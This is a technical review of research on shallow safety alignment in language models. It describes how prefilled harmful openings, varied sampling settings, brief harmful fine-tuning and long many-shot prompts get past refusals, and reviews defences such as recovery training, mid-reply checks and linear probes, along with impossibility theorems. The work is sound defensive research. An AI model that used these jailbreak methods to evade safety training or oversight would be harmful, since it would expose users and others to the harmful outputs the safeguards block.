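Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied two older chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, alongside the base models they came from. A base model can continue text but has had no training in refusing requests. The team took 330 harmful requests from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and paired each with a harmful answer. At every position $t$ in that answer, they gave the aligned model and the base model the same text so far and measured how much their predictions for the next token differed:

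$$D_t = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. This is the same KL divergence as the penalty in RLHF, applied to one token at a time. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the base model opens with a refusal 10% of the time and the aligned model 99% of the time, the divergence is about 2.2. If the base model later gives one of the tokens a probability of 55% and the aligned model gives it 60%, the divergence is about 0.005.

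In both model families, the divergence between the aligned and base models was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model continued it much as the base model did. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

The researchers then tested how much the opening words of a reply affect the rest. Aligned models nearly always refuse with the same stock phrases. Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the requests, and Gemma with "I am unable" for 96.7%. When the researchers started a base model's reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model finish it, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Even "I apologize" alone reduced it to about 14% in both. These base models had never been trained to refuse, but in ordinary text an apology is seldom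 followed by compliance, so they completed the refusal.

Conversely, when a reply had already begun without a refusal, the aligned models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%. For Llama, the rate was 42.1% after five tokens of a harmful answer and 57.0% after forty.

Chance therefore plays a larger role than the low average failure rate suggests. The probability of a harmful answer is roughly the probability of a bad opening multiplied by the probability that the model continues from it. If a model opens badly 1% of the time and continues in 57% of those cases, it fails 0.57% of the time. Shallow alignment keeps this rate low almost entirely by making bad openings rare, but whether one occurs depends on a few random draws and the decoder's settings. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 54.9% of requests when its answers were sampled repeatedly under different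 temperature and truncation settings, with the requests unchanged.

### Why the training stops there

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the text that models learn from. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, a model that always refuses at the start samples almost no harmful openings, so the reward model rarely penalises what would follow one.

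The tilt formula shows how little this lowers the training objective. Suppose that, after a harmful opening, the reference model breaks off and refuses 1% of the time, and that the reward for doing so is 5β higher than for finishing the harmful answer. At the exact optimum, the odds of refusing are 148 times higher, which raises the probability to about 60%, so the theoretical optimum is not shallow. But if the trained model produces that opening only one time in a million, leaving the refusal rate after it at 1% lowers the objective by less than a millionth of β.

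This account works less well for DPO, because the rejected answers in its training pairs can be complete harmful replies. Training could in principle lower the probability of every token in them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reason it mostly doesn't. When training raises the probability $p$ of a token, the gradient on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$. If the base model gives "Sorry" a 10% chance as the first token, $1-p$ is 0.9. Further into the refusal, the next token may already have a 99% chance, so $1-p$ is 0.01. The gradient is also small for the later tokens of a harmful answer, because they are easy to predict from the earlier ones.

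Their term for this tendency to continue in the same vein is autoregressive consistency. In its strict form, it means that for any small $\epsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model always gives the next token of the training answer a probability above $1-\epsilon$. Their first proposition then limits how much a small change to the weights $\theta$ can alter the predictions at later positions:

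$$\lVert \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t}) \rVert < C\sqrt{2\epsilon} \qquad \text{for } t > t_c$$

Here $C$ is an upper limit on how strongly the weights affect the scores. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 0.14$C$. By the second proposition, the training signal in both DPO and supervised fine-tuning therefore comes mainly from positions up to $t_c$. A theorem extends this to many training steps. If the steps are small enough, the later tokens stay predictable, so their gradients remain small and their probabilities stay close to the base model's.

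The assumption is much stronger than the data support. On Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that this supports a weaker version of their assumption. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound is $C$, which implies no reduction. The theorem therefore describes an extreme case of a real but milder tendency. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the shortage of harmful openings among the samples is the more direct explanation.

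*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weaker training of later tokens to position itself. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that affect them receive training signal from many terms of the loss. Later tokens contribute mainly to their own term, and their signal passes through longer chains of computation. The paper argues this informally, without a proof. In its tests on Llama 3.1 8B, per-token KL fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5 further in, as expected under either account.

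A surprising token late in a reply should produce a strong training signal if predictability is the cause, but a weak one if position is. Qi and colleagues showed that 256 examples with refusals up to 100 tokens into a harmful reply were enough to change a model's behaviour at those positions. They didn't design the experiment to separate the two accounts, but the result fits the predictability account better.

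### How fine-tuning removes the protection

An aligned model gives harmful openings a very low probability, so fine-tuning on harmful answers produces its largest gradients at the first few tokens, where the protection is. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the test requests before harmful fine-tuning, 22.4% after two gradient steps, and 87.9% after six.

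Harmless data can have a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. Fine-tuning the same model to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers to 23.4%, while Gemma's hardly changed. Qi and colleagues then modified the training loss to keep the probabilities of the first five tokens close to the aligned model's. With this constraint, the rate was 3.2% after fine-tuning on the summarising data and 4.6% after fine-tuning on the harmful data, compared with 88.9% for the harmful data without it. The quality of the summaries barely suffered. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could impose the constraint, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune without it.

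### Training a model to recover

The most direct remedy is to show the model what it never sees in ordinary training. Qi and colleagues wrote examples in which a reply begins harmfully, breaks off and refuses, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on them together with ordinary requests and the model's own earlier answers. The per-token KL rose at later positions, and the model failed less often in all their tests:

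| Test on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|
| Reply already contains 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply already contains 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Jailbreaks found by automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The model's win rate against an older model on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of a bad opening, lowering the second factor from 57% to 4.5% would cut the failure rate from 0.57% to 0.045%. The jailbreak result is weaker, since about half of these attacks that worked before the training still worked after it.

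Recovery also generalises less well than these figures suggest. Lyu and colleagues trained the same model in this way, then tested it with harmful text at different places in a reply. The model continued harmfully in 3.8% of cases when 25 tokens of harmful text came at the start. When the harmful text came partway through a refusal, the rate was 18.4% with 25 tokens and 34.3% with 100. Training on interruptions at many positions, each time using the one the model was most likely to continue, reduced these last two rates to 2.7% and 5.9% but gave no further protection at the start of a reply. Results on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were broadly similar, so the models seem to learn to recover mainly from the kinds of interruption they were trained on.

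Bach and colleagues tried to finish the original training instead. They trained the models further, penalising tokens that the base model still rated more highly than the aligned model did in harmful contexts. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, and few were harmful in themselves. When a reply already contained harmful text, the share of harmful continuations fell from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 96.1% to 16.4% in Qwen3-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by less than one percentage point.

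Later fine-tuning can also undo much of the effect of deeper training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Gemma-2-9B that had been given recovery training. When a reply already contained 100 harmful tokens, the model refused to continue about 90% of the time. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, it refused about 10% of the time.

### Checking the reply while the model writes it

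Any-depth alignment is a form of inference-time alignment, which steers or selects outputs during generation without changing the model's weights. Chat models receive conversations in a format that marks the start of the assistant's turn, and in safety training, refusals come directly after this marker. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting the marker again in the middle of a harmful reply often makes the model refuse.

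Their simpler method uses this as a check every hundred tokens or so. The software makes a temporary copy of the reply, inserts the marker and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If the model refuses, the software stops the reply and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and the reply continues. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model released in May 2025, refused less than 25% of the time once a reply contained 100 harmful tokens. With the check, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens.

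The other method reads the model's internal state at the inserted marker. A linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in that state, decides whether the reply is harmful. On Gemma-2-9B, with 500 harmful tokens already in the reply, the methods compared as follows across four sets of requests:

| Method | Harmful replies refused or stopped |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0% to 1.3% |
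| Recovery training | 47.0% to 61.3% |
| Marker, then a short continuation | 79.2% to 93.6% |
| Marker, then a linear probe | 99.7% to 100% |

The probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of the requests in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words. It still caught over 99% of harmful replies after 1,000 steps of the harmless fine-tuning that had undone recovery training. The network evidently still represented the difference between harmful and harmless text after it had stopped refusing. Zhang and colleagues call this innate alignment, but the probe learned from thousands of labelled conversations. It may be detecting a distinction that the network acquired from its original text data, with or without safety training.

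A few harmful tokens may still reach the user before a check stops the reply. The probe also needs access to internal states, which some hosted services don't provide, and someone who runs the model on their own machine can switch the checks off.

### Moving the decision to the front

In *SHALLOWDEFEND* (October 2026), Ma, Liu and colleagues accept that a short stretch of text determines the rest of the reply, and try to make that stretch a considered decision. Their model describes the user's intent and whether helping could cause harm, writes a label such as "comply" or "refuse", and then replies. They train it with reinforcement learning on conversations known in advance to be harmful or benign. In the simpler version, a rule gives a reward of 1 if the label is right and the reply isn't empty, so this version needs no judge model.

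The tests used attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Averaged over five benchmarks, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. The main drawback was an increase in wrongful refusals, which rose on XSTest from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. The attacks followed fixed scripts, so these results don't cover an attacker who adapts to the defence.

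Per-token KL divergence between the trained model and an untrained one with the same instructions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. The label also strongly affected whether the reply was safe. When the researchers wrote "refuse" into an untrained model's output, every reply was safe, and when they wrote "comply", safety fell sharply. Trained models remained much safer than untrained ones even after a forced "comply", so training had changed more than the choice of label.

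Random sampling seldom changed the trained models' decision to refuse. Across twelve samples for each of 104 harmful requests, drawn under varied temperature and truncation settings, the trained models chose to comply at most 0.2% of the time. An untrained Llama occasionally switched to "comply", and about two-thirds of those replies were harmful. Training gave only limited protection when harmful text followed a "refuse" label. The trained Llama resisted short passages well but longer ones less well, and the trained Qwen did only slightly better than the untrained Qwen.

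### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models write out some reasoning before the reply, which gives them a chance to recognise a harmful request first. They can still fail to refuse once a reply has begun with harmful text. Zhang and colleagues report that the refusal rate of gpt-oss, a reasoning model, fell from nearly 100% to below 10% when a reply already contained 25 harmful tokens. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, reinserting the marker restored refusals less reliably, though the probe still detected nearly all harmful replies.

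A model sometimes reasons about safety too late for it to help. Bach and colleagues examined 384 replies by Qwen3-8B that began with harmful text. The model discussed safety in 145 of them, but 136 of those were still harmful, usually because the discussion came after the harmful content. After the additional training, it discussed safety in 231 replies, of which 196 were safe.

These tests fix the start of the reply, so they don't measure how often a reasoning model would produce such an opening on its own. The KL evidence also has a gap here, because Bach and colleagues measured KL on Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning stage, and Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with its built-in reasoning on but measured KL with it off. The vulnerability carries over to at least some reasoning models, but it is unclear whether training mainly changes the start of the reasoning, all of the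 reasoning or the start of the reply.

### What changes inside the network

Depth can also refer to the network's layers. A language model passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts it before the last one produces the scores. Two methods could affect the output similarly but change these vectors differently. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on three small models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B.

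At each layer, they trained a linear probe to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. An accurate probe means that the layer contains information about preferences in an easily readable form. It doesn't show that the model uses the information. In all three models the probes worked best in the early-to-middle or middle-to-late layers, but the methods affected their accuracy differently. The table compares this with scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality:

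| Method | What it learns from | Effect on preference information | Llama score (6.33 before) | Qwen score (7.35 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Sampled answers with rewards | Largely unchanged | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| SimPO | Fixed pairs, without a reference model | Largely unchanged | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| KTO | Single answers marked good or bad | Easier to read | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| GRPO | Groups of sampled answers, scored against each other | Easier to read | 6.36 | 7.35 |
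| DPO | Fixed pairs, with a reference model | Harder to read in Llama and Qwen | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| ORPO | Fixed pairs, combined with ordinary fine-tuning | Harder to read in Llama and Qwen | 2.12 | 5.41 |

DPO and ORPO seem to degrade the information in different ways. Sinha and colleagues trained a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the internal vectors of two models using a common set of features. Many features shared with the original model pointed in new directions after DPO, while many were weaker after ORPO. The team suggests that the damage comes from using the gap between two answers' probabilities as a stand-alone training signal, and groups SimPO with PPO as a method that improves the model iteratively. This explanation looks doubtful because SimPO learned from the same fixed pairs as DPO but left the information largely intact.

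How easily a probe can read preferences from a model is also weak evidence of how safely the model will behave. DPO made the information harder to read but slightly improved both scores, whereas KTO made it the easiest to read but slightly lowered both. ORPO was the only method that both worsened the representations and clearly reduced quality, and in SmolLM3 it did little harm to either.

The experiment also differs considerably from the training of a commercial model. Sinha and colleagues used models of 3 to 4 billion parameters that had already been trained to follow instructions, so the experiment measured the effect of an additional round of training. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adjusts small added matrices. The training data, UltraFeedback, records general preferences between answers, so the results can't show which of the six methods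 would make refusals hold further into a reply.

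## Can training bring the probability of a failure to zero?

Deeper safety training made harmful continuations rarer in the tests on Llama and Gemma, but some remained. Several theorems address whether any amount of training could eliminate them. The simplest rules out a probability of exactly zero but gives no useful estimate of the probability that remains. Stronger results show that some prompt will elicit a rare behaviour, or that a model will make false statements at a certain rate, but they depend on assumptions that training may be able to violate.

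### Positive probabilities and exact zeros

Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so finite training never removes an output entirely. (Computers do round a probability to zero when it is too small for their number format, at about 10⁻⁴⁵ for 32-bit numbers.) *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, notes that a model that gives every string a positive probability has some chance of producing a false statement. But this argument doesn't set a minimum for that chance, and a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ would never occur in practice.

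The exponential tilt is never zero either. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) point out in *Mission Impossible* that a model trained with a KL penalty can therefore still give every harmful answer the reference model could give, even if the probability is close to zero.

Truncation does produce exact zeros, and an answer becomes impossible if top-p sampling removes even one of its tokens at the step where that token is due. But a failure is usually a meaning, and a meaning has many wordings. If $H$ is the set of all answers to $x$ that count as a given failure, then

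$$P(\text{failure} \mid x) = \sum_{y \in H} P(y \mid x)$$

and the sum is zero only if truncation blocks every answer in $H$. Removing "Sure" as an opening can still leave a harmful answer that begins with "Certainly" or "Step 1". Greedy decoding goes furthest, since on repeatable hardware each input then fails either always or never. Exact zeros for individual inputs are therefore easy to obtain, and the harder question is whether some other input makes the model fail.

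### Behavior Expectation Bounds

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, such an input always exists. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one kind of behaviour, such as politeness. A model's behaviour after a prompt $s$ is the average score of the next sentence it samples:

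$$B_{P}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s)}\,[\,B(s')\,]$$

They treat the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Sampling works as if a random draw before the text began selected one component to generate all of it, the bad one with probability $\alpha$ and the good one otherwise. Training that suppresses the bad behaviour makes $\alpha$ small.

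The theorem needs two further conditions. The bad component must have an average score no higher than some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt. The two components must also be distinguishable: after any number of sentences sampled from $P_-$, the KL divergence between their predictions for the next sentence must average more than $\beta$. This $\beta$ measures evidence per sentence and is unrelated to the penalty weight in RLHF. Under these conditions, Theorem 1 guarantees that for any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, with a length in sentences of

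$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The proof amounts to Bayesian updating. Given a prompt $s$, the odds that the bad component is the one writing are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

For text sampled from the bad component, the logarithm of the second factor grows by more than $\beta$ per sentence on average. If the average over all prompts of $n$ sentences exceeds $n\beta$, at least one prompt must exceed it too. As the odds rise, the model's predictions approach those of the bad component. Wolf and colleagues show that the two average scores differ by at most

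$$2 \cdot \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)}$$

This falls below $\epsilon$ once $P_+(s)/P_-(s)$ is less than $\alpha\epsilon/4$, and the theorem follows.

Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a million and each sentence supplies one nat of evidence, which multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7.

| Sentences typical of the bad component | Probability that the bad component is writing |
|---|---|
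| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 14 | 55% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

The odds are about even after 14 sentences, because the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. Training that reduced $\alpha$ a further thousandfold, to one in a billion, would add only seven sentences. Bringing the average score within 0.1 of $\gamma$ takes 18 sentences for the original $\alpha$, according to the formula in Theorem 1.

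Three more theorems cover common protections. Theorem 2 shows that placing a protective prompt before the user's text lengthens the required attack in proportion to the protective prompt's length. Theorem 3 covers conversations, where the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good component. The attacker must write more in total to outweigh them, but can spread the text over several turns. Theorem 4 covers sampling $n$ answers and keeping the best-scoring one. The attack then succeeds only if all $n$ answers are bad, so it must be $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences longer, or about seven sentences when $n$ is 1,000 and $\beta$ is one nat per sentence. Theorems 2 and 3 need extra assumptions about how the components differ.

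### What the Llama experiments measured

Nobody knows how to extract such components from a real model. Wolf and colleagues approximated the bad component by fine-tuning Llama 2 13B chat on statements expressing an unwanted behaviour, such as the negative side of "agreeableness". They prompted the original chat model with text from the fine-tuned model, sampled 32 replies after each sentence of that text, and judged each reply by its first sentence alone.

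The divergence between the stand-in and the chat model fell as the prompt grew. A straight line fitted to the first three sentences put $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$, the prompt length at which the theory predicts even odds of a bad reply, at about 3. The replies turned bad at a similar length, and a protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. A few sentences were therefore enough to turn the replies bad, even though the prompts came from a stand-in, without access to any true component.

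The format of the prompts mattered, however. In these tests, the chat format's turn markers separated the statements. In a separate experiment, line breaks separated the stand-in's statements, and the chat model resisted the statements. The researchers could therefore use the chat model to represent the good component, and they estimated $\beta$ at about 20.

That estimate also shows that a stand-in can be far from a true component. If a model contains $P_-$ with weight $\alpha$, then $P(s)$ is never less than $\alpha P_-(s)$, so the divergence between them over any length of text can't exceed $\log(1/\alpha)$. At 20 nats per sentence, the divergence reaches 40 nats after two sentences, which would require an $\alpha$ below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The fine-tuning evidently produced a distribution that had very little weight in the chat model, if it was a component at all.

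Wolf and colleagues also repeated the test on the pretrained model and estimated a $\beta$ about a fifth of the chat model's. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish from good behaviour. If training lowered $\alpha$ from 1% to one in a million but raised $\beta$ from 1 to 5, the prompt needed for even odds of bad behaviour would shrink from about 4.6 sentences to 2.8. In the experiments, though, the pretrained model began giving bad replies after a single sentence, sooner than the chat model, so RLHF was not counterproductive overall.

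### Is a trained model such a mixture?

Any model can be written as some mixture, for instance by grouping its text according to the kind of source it resembles. Theorem 1 also requires the bad component to stay bad after every prompt, which is a more demanding condition. A component that starts badly but then breaks off and apologises doesn't meet it. Training a model to recover from harmful openings is meant to produce that behaviour everywhere, and if it fully succeeded, Theorem 1 would no longer apply.

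In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether models follow Bayes' theorem when they learn a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. They derived a curve from the theorem for how the probability of the next example should rise with the number of examples already given, and compared its fit with that of three curves that don't assume Bayesian updating.

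Arora and colleagues began with small models trained on text from five known random processes, for which the mixture is correct by construction. When fitted to the first 5% of the data and used to predict the rest, the Bayesian curve had an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the next best curve. On seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the four curves fitted about equally well, with average errors between 0.160 and 0.168. They therefore say that a Bayesian account is compatible with the behaviour of real models, but don't claim to have proved it.

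Their comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning is closer to the theorem. Tuning lowered the estimated prior probability of unsafe behaviour, which corresponds to $\alpha$. But in a many-shot jailbreak, as the prompt filled with examples of unsafe answers, the tuned model's estimated probability of the behaviour still rose until it levelled off near its maximum. The mixture picture predicts this result.

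It is less clear whether more training could remove a component. In the toy models, a small amount of supervised fine-tuning changed the priors but left the model's knowledge of each process largely intact. Larger amounts also damaged its knowledge of the unwanted processes, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before the priors shifted. DPO affected the model's knowledge more than supervised fine-tuning did, including its knowledge of the preferred process. As DPO continued, all four curves fitted worse. Heavy training can therefore produce a model that the mixture description no longer fits, though that alone doesn't make the model safe. Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may leave knowledge intact because it uses far less computation than pretraining.

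Training could also leave the component in place but make it hard to distinguish. Wolf and colleagues show that a long enough prompt can still work if the evidence per sentence shrinks slowly as the prompt grows. By their approximation, if the evidence starts at one nat and falls with the square root of the prompt's length, the prompt in the example needs about 190 sentences instead of 14. If the evidence instead halves with every sentence, the total never exceeds two nats, so a typical prompt would raise the odds about sevenfold at most, from one in a million to seven in a million. Nobody has shown that RLHF or DPO produces such a rapid decline.

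### The cost of the prompt and the size of the context

Theorem 1 proves that a successful prompt exists, but an attacker still has to find it. The proof builds one by sampling from the bad component, which an attacker can't do directly. Wolf and colleagues reply that a stand-in worked in practice, and they prove in a further theorem that most sufficiently long prompts sampled from the bad component succeed if the evidence doesn't vary too much between prompts. The guaranteed length is an upper limit, so shorter attacks may exist. The theorem is much less informative about ordinary traffic. Few customers write 14 sentences in the style of the behaviour that training suppressed, so a low failure rate across their requests is consistent with the proof.

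A real model can also read only a limited amount of text, called its context window. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a well-aligned model. But with a limit of 1,000 sentences, ruling out even odds at one nat per sentence would require an $\alpha$ below 10⁻⁴³⁴. With a limit of ten sentences, an $\alpha$ below about 1 in 22,000 would be enough at one nat per sentence, but at 20 nats per sentence it would have to be below 10⁻⁸⁷. Short limits would therefore help only against behaviour that is hard to distinguish, and they would exclude many legitimate uses.

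Behavior Expectation Bounds also has no term for anything outside the model. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) lists external protections, including programs that enforce rules on a model's output or restrict what its tools can do. If a fixed rule blocks an output, the combined system gives that output a probability of zero, even if a prompt gets the model to generate it. The same manuscript claims a more general limit on AI security and alignment by extending Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Arguments of that type can establish that exceptions exist, but not how often they would occur in practice.

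### Later impossibility theorems

Su and colleagues replaced the single sentences of earlier theory with longer passages and separated each prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous procedure, and a query, the words that ask for it. The attacker may change only the query. They count the model as jailbroken on a concept if harmful answers have a total probability of at least $p$, since someone who asks about $1/p$ times can then expect one. They assume that each rewording can shift the distribution of answers by no more than a distance $\epsilon$. Their Theorem 2, titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", gives the attacker a chance of success of at least

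$$1 - \gamma_s\,\big(1 - \Phi(a_\epsilon)\big)$$

The factor $1 - \Phi(a_\epsilon)$ represents the size of the very safe region among all possible distributions of answers, and $\gamma_s$ measures how much more densely training concentrates models there than chance would. Harmful answers usually outnumber safe ones, so the region is tiny and the bound can be close to 1. But if training puts a model entirely inside the region, the product is at least 1 and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the attacker can succeed. Su and colleagues also assume that alignment leaves the harmful answers possible. The theorem therefore proves that training has to be extremely precise to prevent every such jailbreak, which is a weaker claim than the title makes.

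The proposed remedy adds a request to follow ethical standards to the harmful prompts given to the reference model, and the KL penalty then compares the model in training with that reference. With this change to DPO, the average success rate of eleven kinds of attack fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench and from 28.4% to 20.9% on AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests. The tests used greedy decoding, so the remaining successes were not due to random sampling.

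*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves an impossibility result without assuming a mixture. It assumes instead that the functions involved are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. If two such functions agree exactly on any open region, they agree everywhere on the connected space around it. Therefore, no single setting of the weights can match one required function exactly on harmful inputs and a different one exactly on benign inputs. This rules out only exact matches, and an analytic function can still come extremely close to a required value. For example, the logistic function $\sigma(t)$ from the Bradley-Terry model is analytic and never reaches 0 or 1, but $\sigma(-100)$ is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The proof also requires continuous regions of inputs, whereas typed text corresponds to isolated points.

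### A lower bound on false statements

Kalai and Vempala's bound gives a rate for ordinary errors in calibrated models. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) explains calibration with the example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if about 30% of the statements to which it assigns a probability near 30% are true.

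Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer the ones missing from its training data. The total probability of these unseen facts is called the missing mass. The share of facts that appear exactly once is an estimate of it, because a fact that appeared once could easily have been absent. A calibrated model assigns about that much probability to statements it has not seen, and nearly all such statements are false, since each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dataset in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once. A model trained only to predict that text should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

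The bound also has an error term, which *Innovation* (2026) gives as order $Kn/|U|$, where $n$ is the number of training documents, $|U|$ is the number of possible statements absent from them, and $K$ is a constant for how sparse the facts are. Without a further assumption about how regular the probabilities are, a large enough corpus makes the bound uninformative. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* found in experiments that the exact relation between rare facts, calibration and errors varied widely across models and data, so the bound is more useful for predicting the direction of the effect than the error rate.

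Kalai and colleagues generalise the result by treating generation as a classification problem. They show a classifier an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors and ask which is which. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share it gets wrong when it relies on the model's own probabilities, then the model's rate of false statements satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

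Here $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it rates above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and their total probability in the training data. With a classification error of 10%, one valid statement for every 364 false ones, and a $\delta$ of 0.01, the model must make false statements at least 18.7% of the time. If $\delta$ is 0.2 instead, the bound is below zero.

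A model can escape the bound by abstaining. If it always answers "I don't know", it makes no false statements. If that sentence has a probability of 5% in the training data and 100% in the model, $\delta$ is 0.95, so the bound sets no minimum error rate. Such a model is useless for predicting text, but later training need not preserve calibration. Kalai and colleagues note that RLHF, DPO and feedback from AI models have all reduced false statements. They blame much of what remains on tests that award one point for a correct answer and none for admitting ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If wrong answers lost a point, the same guess would average −0.8. On this account, a poorly chosen reward sustains many of the errors, and developers could change it.

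A model that refuses every request is likewise an exception to the theorems on jailbreaks. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to it because it has no bad component, and Su and colleagues explicitly exclude models that give the same response to everything. The limits therefore concern models that remain useful, and they partly measure how much usefulness a model loses as it is made safer. For questions about birthdays, that loss is small, because a model can decline just the questions it is unsure about. Disguised harmful requests are harder to handle, because the model must recognise them before it can decline them.

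### Negligible rather than zero

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts a proof from computability theory that no model can eliminate false answers over infinitely many inputs, but proves that a suitable algorithm with enough good training data can make their probability negligible. For example, a model might be wrong about infinitely many questions that together make up a billionth of its traffic. Engineered systems seldom need a failure rate of zero, so proving that a model's rate can't be zero doesn't by itself show that the model is unsafe. But the paper shows only that a suitable combination of data and algorithm exists, not that anyone could assemble it.

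The probability in that result is still an average over traffic, and a useful definition of "negligible" would also have to cover the inputs an attacker picks. If $X_c$ is the set of inputs that someone could find and send at a cost of at most $c$, the requirement is

$$P(\text{failure} \mid x) \le r \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X_c$$

The limit $r$ must depend on how much harm one failure does and how many chances to fail the system will have. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be acceptable for wrong birthdays but would not be for deleted customer databases.

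In Wolf and colleagues' model, keeping the odds of the bad component below $r$ after $n$ sentences of attack requires its initial weight, $\alpha$, to be below about $r e^{-\beta n}$. If $r$ is one in a million, $\beta$ is one nat per sentence and the attack is 100 sentences long, that limit is about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁰. Halving $\alpha$ adds only about 0.7 of a sentence to the attack. This is less favourable to the defender than cryptography, where each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. No feasible amount of sampling could confirm a probability as low as 4 × 10⁻⁵⁰, so a developer who claimed it would need evidence that training had removed the component, or had left too little difference between it and the rest of the model for a prompt to exploit.

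## What does a small failure probability amount to over many samples?

When theory can't rule out a failure, developers have to estimate how likely it is and how often it will happen in use. Small probabilities add up when one person repeats a request or when millions of people each send a different one. For a repeated request, only the chance of failure on that request matters. Across different requests, the total also depends on how much that chance varies between them, which an average doesn't show.

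### Drawing the same request again

Safety tests often put each question to a model only once. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) put 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and sampled 20 responses to each request from each model, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the 70,080 responses as refusals, partial answers or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests had responses with different labels.

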